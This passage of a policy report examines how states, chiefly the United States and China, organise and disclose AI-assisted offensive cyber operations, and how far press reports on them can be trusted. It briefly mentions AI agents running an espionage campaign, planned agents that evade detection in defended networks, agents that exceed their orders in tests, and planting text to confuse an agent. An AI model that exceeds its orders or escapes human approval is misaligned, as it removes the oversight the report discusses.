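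Since 2021 Chinese rules have also required makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including the MSS. American agencies debate whether to disclose the flaws they find, but American companies don't have to report theirs to the government. As AI models find more flaws, the Chinese rule should give the state more of them, perhaps before users have installed a fix.

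### The evidence on Chinese AI for attack

China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI plays a large part. According to RAND (2026), the PLA sees AI as central to this process, which is one of Xi's top priorities and supports the goal of matching or surpassing the American military by the middle of the century. But China's ambition for military AI covers everything from logistics to drones, so it is little evidence of how the Cyberspace Force uses AI in an intrusion.

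In *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network* (2021), Shicheng Zhou and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, a university run by China's People's Liberation Army, trained an agent by trial and error to choose which machine in a simulated network to attack next and which method to use. The paper publicly links the university to AI for attack. However, companies use penetration testing to check their own security, and researchers in many countries publish similar work. Simulated networks are also far simpler than real ones, and the study predates agents built on large language models.

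*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for cyber, command and control, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. A request is better evidence of what the military wants than a speech, because it shows that someone had a need and probably a budget. It doesn't show that a supplier delivered anything that worked. The PLA presumably also keeps its most sensitive requests off public websites, so offensive work is likely to be underrepresented.

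Leaked Chinese technical documents point more directly to offence. Martin, a journalist at Recorded Future News, reports that they outline efforts to build AI systems that can move through defended networks while avoiding detection. A working system of this kind would be a real advance, because evasion is where frontier models improved least in the published tests. But the documents, much like the Army's papers on ECHOTRIBBLE, only describe a plan.

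Western governments mostly assess China's overall cyber strength. Dutch military intelligence thinks China has probably reached parity with the United States in offensive cyber operations, and that the 2024 reorganisation made its cyber forces faster and more flexible, according to SQ Magazine. Chinese military units reportedly compete to exploit flaws in routers, firewalls and similar devices. The Dutch service adds that many Chinese operations go unnoticed, so any estimate of parity depends on a guess about the undetected ones. The Dutch assessment also covers China's people and methods more than its AI.

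Sutton told the House committee that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in cyber operations. She cited Google's February 2026 finding that attackers used its Gemini model at every stage of an operation. This is good evidence of how attackers behave, because Google can see how people use Gemini. But Sutton referred to "threat actors" in those countries, a phrase that can include criminals, and she did not name a military command.

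Public cases are good evidence that hackers working for the Chinese state use AI to attack. The strongest is the 2025 espionage campaign run largely by AI agents, though Anthropic did not name the Chinese organisation behind it. There is much less evidence about whether China's Cyberspace Force has a dedicated AI unit, or how closely anyone supervises its AI agents.

### Israel, Australia, France and Japan

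In Israel, military intelligence is responsible for cyber offence. Its signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, intercepts communications and conducts cyber operations, while a separate directorate defends the military's networks. The army announced plans for a single cyber command in 2015 but later dropped them. A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the intelligence services in secret.

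Israel's Unit 8200 has a well-documented interest in AI. In March 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. Press reports have also described AI systems that help choose targets for airstrikes. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry over the storage of intercepted phone calls. All of this concerns surveillance and bombing, but Unit 8200 also hacks. Some of its AI work probably helps with intrusions, though no solid public source describes this.

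Australia puts espionage, national cyber defence and offensive operations in one civilian agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, which answers to the defence minister. In 2022 the government gave it A$9.9 billion over ten years for a programme called REDSPICE, which was to triple the agency's offensive capability and pay for AI and machine learning. Of the four countries, Australia therefore has the closest official link between an offensive body and AI, but the government listed offensive capability and AI as separate items and didn't say that the AI was for attacks. An independent inspector-general can examine the agency's operations and demand documents. The parliamentary intelligence committee has a narrower role and can't review particular operations.

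France's military cyber command, COMCYBER, reports to the chief of the defence staff. In 2019 the government published a doctrine for offensive cyber operations, and in 2024 the armed forces ministry set up an agency for defence AI that serves the whole ministry. There is no clear public link between the two. The French constitution requires the government to inform Parliament within three days of sending forces to intervene abroad, but it is unclear whether hacking a foreign server would count.

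Japan changed its law in 2025 to let the police and the military enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, and the system is due to be fully running in 2027. An independent commission must normally approve such an action beforehand, a stricter check than the American rules provide. The defence ministry's 2024 AI policy lists cybersecurity among seven priority areas, but presents AI there as a way to protect networks. Even so, Japan may have to decide early how much autonomy to give AI, because an attack as fast as the fastest AI intrusions would leave officials little time to get the commission's approval before it succeeded.

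### No acknowledged counterpart

No other government seems to have publicly acknowledged a body like the American task forces, set up to bring frontier models into a cyber command that conducts offensive operations. Some may not need one, since the NCF already has military and intelligence staff under one commander, and Australia's agency runs all its missions within a single organisation. Either could start using a new model through an ordinary internal decision that outsiders would never hear about.

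| Country | Who attacks | Relation to intelligence and defence | Public link between AI and cyber offence | Outside oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Force | Staff from both the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies; no network defence role | An official's personal proposal; a plan to connect AI targeting with cyber operations | Parliamentary committee, commissioner and tribunal |
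| China | Cyberspace Force, Ministry of State Security, contractors | Military and civilian intelligence work separately | Military research, leaked documents, and a 2025 espionage campaign | None independent of the Party |
| Israel | Unit 8200 | Part of military intelligence; another directorate defends | None confirmed; AI used for surveillance and airstrikes | Knesset subcommittee |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | One agency spies, defends and attacks | Both funded by one programme, with no stated connection | Inspector-general; parliamentary committee with a narrower role |
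| France | COMCYBER | Military command | None | Parliament, with unclear reach over cyber operations |
| Japan | Police and military | Limited to disabling servers used in serious attacks | Defensive AI only | Independent commission, normally in advance |

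## How these programmes become public and how far the reports can be trusted

General Haugh announced Cyber Command's first AI task force in a speech. Lieutenant General Eubank set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 and described it at a conference four months later. The joint task force of 2026 became public because insiders told a reporter about an internal email, and ECHOTRIBBLE became public because the Army had circulated papers to companies. These sources provide different kinds of evidence, and the people who released the information usually had a reason to do so.

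### What each kind of source can prove

Unnamed officials are often the only source on a secret body. They are most reliable on simple facts they witnessed. Defense One (2026) described Rudd's first meeting with all his staff, citing two people familiar with it. One recalled that he urged staff to work with allies "until it hurts". The other recalled him saying that the NSA should keep watching Russia and China despite the administration's focus on the southern border. Each remark comes from only one source, but the account is still fairly reliable because many colleagues heard the same speech and could have contradicted it.

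Officials' opinions of these programmes are less reliable than their factual claims. An official told The Record that one internal study at Cyber Command, meant to produce "quick wins", had been "kind of a big nothingburger". The study probably took place, but readers can't tell whether the official judged it fairly or was biased by having lost an argument about it.

Budget documents are harder to dismiss because officials have to defend them before Congress. They show that a command asked for a certain sum for a stated purpose, but not that Congress granted the money, that the command spent it as described, or that the tools worked.

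Written testimony goes through a security review. In Rudd's April statement, nearly every paragraph starts with "(U)", for unclassified. He lists "exploitation" among the uses of AI without giving an example, but examples may exist in a classified version. Officials risk a lot by lying to a committee that can also question them in closed session, but they can choose what to leave out. According to Legis1, a website that follows Congress, one exchange at the House hearing on 21 April showed how little the witnesses would discuss in public. Yet Rudd spoke openly about how the armed services rank cyber forces among their other needs. Testimony is therefore a better guide to staffing and money than to operations.

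Remarks at conferences and in interviews don't bind anyone. Reid Novotny told Axios in April that Cyber Command would never release a tool with no human in the loop. By mid-September, Ronzelle Green, who came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had replaced him as chief AI officer (Graham, 2026, *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command*). Green may agree with Novotny, but a written policy would have stayed in force after Novotny left.

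Officials also like to publicise successes. President Trump and others said that a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the January raid on Venezuela. Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief* that experts thought hackers might have been involved, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the outages on their own. Rudd has confirmed that Cyber Command took part in the raid, which is good evidence of its role but much weaker evidence that hackers caused the power cuts.

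Papers sent to contractors tend to reveal more, because a company can't bid on a vague description. The Army's leaked answers to companies about ECHOTRIBBLE discuss attack more openly than officials have at public events. But they describe what the Army wants, and prototypes often fall short.

Contractors publish for their customers, and a company that sells cyber tools has little reason to report that the threat is modest. Their test results can still be useful if they explain how they checked them, as Booz Allen did. A command's own publicity has the same weakness. In Roman's article for Army Cyber Command, the command's former head, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, calls AI "not a luxury" but "a necessity", a claim that readers cannot check. The article's target date for semi-autonomous agents is more useful because readers can compare it with later events.

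An official denial is more informative when it disputes a specific detail, such as a date or name, because reporters can check it. The Pentagon's denial about its Technology Support Office named no particular claim, so readers can't use it to rule out any of the reporting.

### One email, many headlines

Politico published *New Pentagon task force races to bring powerful AI tools* on 20 May 2026, according to the news comparison service Ground News (2026). Politico gave its sources anonymity because they were not authorised to speak publicly about a sensitive effort. Citing Rudd's email, the article described a study of how to use AI models safely "in all aspects of its missions". This phrase is the best public evidence of the group's mandate, but Politico did not put it in quotation marks, so the wording is probably the reporter's summary and not Rudd's own.

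News outlets differ on the number of sources. The Decoder counts three people familiar with the effort, Gizmodo mentions a leaked email and two anonymous sources, and Cybersecurity Italia mentions two sources with access to the email. All of them could be right if three people knew about the task force and two had seen the email. The exact number matters little, since people who read the same email can confirm only its existence and contents. Only a source with other knowledge could say whether the group will ever work on attacks. Rudd neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Cybersecurity Italia.

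Politico's headline was about bringing AI to sensitive networks. Gizmodo's headline said the Pentagon planned to "adopt and weaponize" the models, although its article compared the group's aims to Project Glasswing and inferred the offensive part from the rest of the story. The Greek magazine LiFO used nearly the same two verbs, so it may have worked from Gizmodo as well as from Politico. The Gizmodo and LiFO articles both described the broad mandate, but their headlines changed its meaning.

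Claude Mythos also became more prominent from one version to the next. According to Gizmodo, Politico wrote that the Pentagon was "likely to explore" using the model. LiFO put Mythos at the centre of the plans. In Serbia, the headline of Kurir's *PENTAGON SE SPREMA ZA ERU SAJBER NAPADA VEŠTAČKOM INTELIGENCIJOM* announced an era of AI cyberattacks and a special unit called "Mythos", but no other account mentions a unit by that name. The article itself correctly describes a group that will assess safe uses in military missions, cyber defence and intelligence.

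One of the shortest chains of reporting ends at PulseAugur's *Pentagon launches AI task force for offensive cyber operations*, a summary that a Google model wrote from a single Mastodon post. The post described a task force to explore "AI tools with offensive hacking capabilities". It used "offensive" to describe what the tools can do, but the title uses the word to describe the task force's purpose. Almost any leading model now has some ability to hack, so a group could use such tools for unrelated work, such as sorting email.

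The Russian newspaper Kommersant was more careful than most. Its headline, which announced a special unit for mastering AI, was more neutral than that of the American site Gizmodo. The article quoted retired general Charles Moore calling such a unit a necessity and gave his full list of uses for AI tools, which puts detecting threats and ranking vulnerabilities before defensive and offensive operations. This weakens the worry that distorted coverage will necessarily alarm foreign governments, whose analysts can also read Politico.

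Readers can also mistake when a task force was set up or which one a report is about. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* summarises the August news about Lexington. Its headline suggests a new body, though the text correctly dates it to April. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon has another task force to speed up the use of GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. A claim about "the Pentagon's AI task force" could refer to either body, and only one of them works on top-secret networks.

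### More than 8,000 missions

Official numbers can mislead even when they are accurate. Rudd told the House Armed Services Committee in April that Cyber Command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, and expected to exceed that number in 2026. He "did not elaborate" on the figures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Rudd also left the figure out of his written statement to the Senate a week later, where he might have defined it.

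A year earlier Lieutenant General Joe Hartman, then acting head of the command, had reported "over 6,000 successful operations" in 2024, about 25% more than in 2023, according to Rev's transcript, *Cyber Defense and Warfare Hearing*. Rudd's figures imply about 6,400 missions for 2024 (8,000 ÷ 1.25), which fits Hartman's number, so the two generals were probably counting the same thing under different names. If so, the total rose by more than half in two years. But if Hartman left out failures and Rudd included them, part of the increase comes from the change in definition.

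*US Cyber and Special Ops Now Central to Modern Warfare*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS carried by NewKerala, contains another error introduced in retelling. It gives the 25% increase as "from 2020". Over five years, that would be less than 5% a year, and a reader would conclude that the command had barely become busier.

Nobody outside the command knows what counts as a mission. The year's total of 8,000 works out at about 22 a day. If the 133 teams of the Cyber Mission Force carried them all out, each team averaged about 60, or more than one a week. Gaining hidden access to a well-defended foreign network can take months, so either most of the missions must have been much smaller jobs or the command counted each step separately.

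Rudd's written statement describes a range of work in support of operations in Latin America, including protecting forces, hardening the military's own systems and hunting for intruders on partners' networks. "Hunt forward" missions made up only about 0.3% of the 8,000 missions in 2025. If the command counts hardening a group of military computers as a mission, most of the 8,000 could have taken place on American networks.

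The number of offensive missions is also unknown. Everything Rudd has said is consistent with about 400, if 5% were offensive, or about 4,000, if half were. The 25% increase could have come entirely from defensive work.

AI will make such counts even harder to interpret. If the command counted each group's daily search as a mission, Task Force Lexington's 17 groups of agents would add about 6,200 missions a year with hardly any extra staff. An agent that spent a whole year inside one foreign network might count as one mission. A higher total for 2026 would then be a poor measure of how much the command had done, and would not show how much it had attacked.

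In the 2025 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Don Bacon, asked the military for readiness figures that were "meaningful, accurate, and honest", and said Congress didn't request them "to hear good news". The same standard would suit the mission count. The most useful change would be to split it into the three kinds of operation in American doctrine, followed by adding a separate figure for missions in which an AI agent acted without a person's approval.

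### Why officials speak and why they stay silent

Officials have an obvious reason to talk about these programmes, which is to win funding. In September 2026 Sutton told a conference that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have", and a growing mission count supports that argument in budget discussions. The claim may well be true, but officials who want a bigger force have no reason to publish the figures that would let others test it.

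Recruitment is another reason these programmes become public. The command competes with private companies for hackers, and Hartman told the House committee that it could offer "exquisite operations" that people can't take part in elsewhere. It can hardly make that offer without revealing that such operations happen. The Army also has to tell companies what it wants to buy, and it could hardly have attracted proposals for ECHOTRIBBLE without making the programme known.

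Deterrence works only if the adversary knows about the threat. Hartman said the command wanted a credible capability to dissuade others from attacking American infrastructure. But details would show an enemy what to repair, so officials gain most by revealing that they have an impressive capability without explaining how it works. They can do this very well by publishing a large number without defining what it counts.

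Publishing is sometimes part of an operation. After hunt-forward missions, the command often releases samples of the malware it found. Rudd says this makes internet users safer and frustrates the military and intelligence operations of authoritarian governments, since malware is much less useful once every security company can recognise it.

Governments also have real reasons for secrecy. If an official explains how the United States knows about a foreign hacking team, the team will look for the spy or the hidden access that exposed it. Operators also need surprise, and defenders who knew which model an AI agent used could test that model at leisure and plant text on their machines to confuse it.

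Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell whether information is withheld for that reason or a legitimate one. If the Army kept its AI agents' error rates secret, outsiders wouldn't know whether it did so to avoid helping China or because the rates were high.

### How much more could commands publish?

The case for more disclosure is strongest for rules and overall figures. A foreign government would gain little from knowing that American AI agents need a person's approval before they disable a server, that lawyers must review an agent again when its model changes, or that a certain number of agents have exceeded their orders in tests. Congress and the public would learn a great deal, and outside lawyers and engineers could find mistakes in published rules that insiders have missed.

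Governments have published information about secret intelligence and cyber work before. Each year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an estimate of how many foreign targets the government monitors under Section 702, a surveillance law that Rudd calls one of his command's primary sources of intelligence. Britain's National Cyber Force has published its operating principles. Neither disclosure seems to have stopped the organisation concerned from doing its work.

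In a memo on a pilot that will use AI to manage classified information, the Pentagon also blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. This is an argument for sorting secrets better, not necessarily for having fewer of them. But if the department can't sort its secrets reliably, classification is weak evidence that publishing something would do harm.

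Defenders of secrecy have good replies. Published rules can help an enemy. A target that knows an agent must wait for approval before the final step also knows it has time to find the agent. If the command publishes a list of places its agents will never enter, an enemy may move its servers there. Facts that look harmless separately can also reveal an operation when combined. If a monthly count of offensive operations jumped during a crisis with Iran, Tehran would know to search its networks.

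The Pentagon also has a reason not to correct false stories. If it denied every untrue report, its silence about the others would confirm them. Refusing to comment on any report avoids this, but leaves Kurir's report of a "Mythos" unit uncorrected. The problem is worse when a report is partly true, because readers who distrust the press may dismiss all of it and others may believe the headline.

These replies are convincing reasons to keep targets, tools, timing and detailed lists of limits secret. They are much less convincing as reasons to withhold a yearly total published months late, or a general rule that a person must approve any action likely to endanger civilians. The law of war already requires commanders to take care of civilians, as every enemy knows. A cyber command could publish both the total and the rule without giving an opponent anything to use, and its officials could then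 cite something firmer than an interview with a general who has since left the post.

### What is known about the main American programmes

The table lists a programme as officially confirmed if a named official or a government publication has acknowledged it. Confirmation applies only to the programme's existence, not to claims about its results.

| Programme | Best public source | Officially confirmed? | What remains unknown |
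|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command's AI Task Force (2024) | Haugh's speech and an article by U.S. Cyber Command | Yes | Which pilots worked, and how many support attacks |
| Joint Cyber Command and NSA task force (2026) | Politico, citing an internal email | No | Its size, budget and deadline, the exact wording of its mandate, and its findings |
| Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations | Budget request for 2027 | Yes, as a request | How much Congress will provide, and the share for offence |
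| Task Force Lexington | Eubank's conference remarks | Yes | Error rates, the models it uses, and any role in attacks |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Web pages of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, and leaked papers published by The Intercept | Partly; the centre acknowledges the project, but the Army has not publicly explained its safeguards | The winning company, the rules of engagement, and whether a prototype works |
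| Project Griffin | The Army's request to companies, reported by DefenseScoop | Yes | How well it performs, and when its agents may act alone |
| NSA tests of Claude Mythos against foreign networks | The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing unnamed current and former officials | No | Whether the tests touched real networks, what they found, and whether operations followed |
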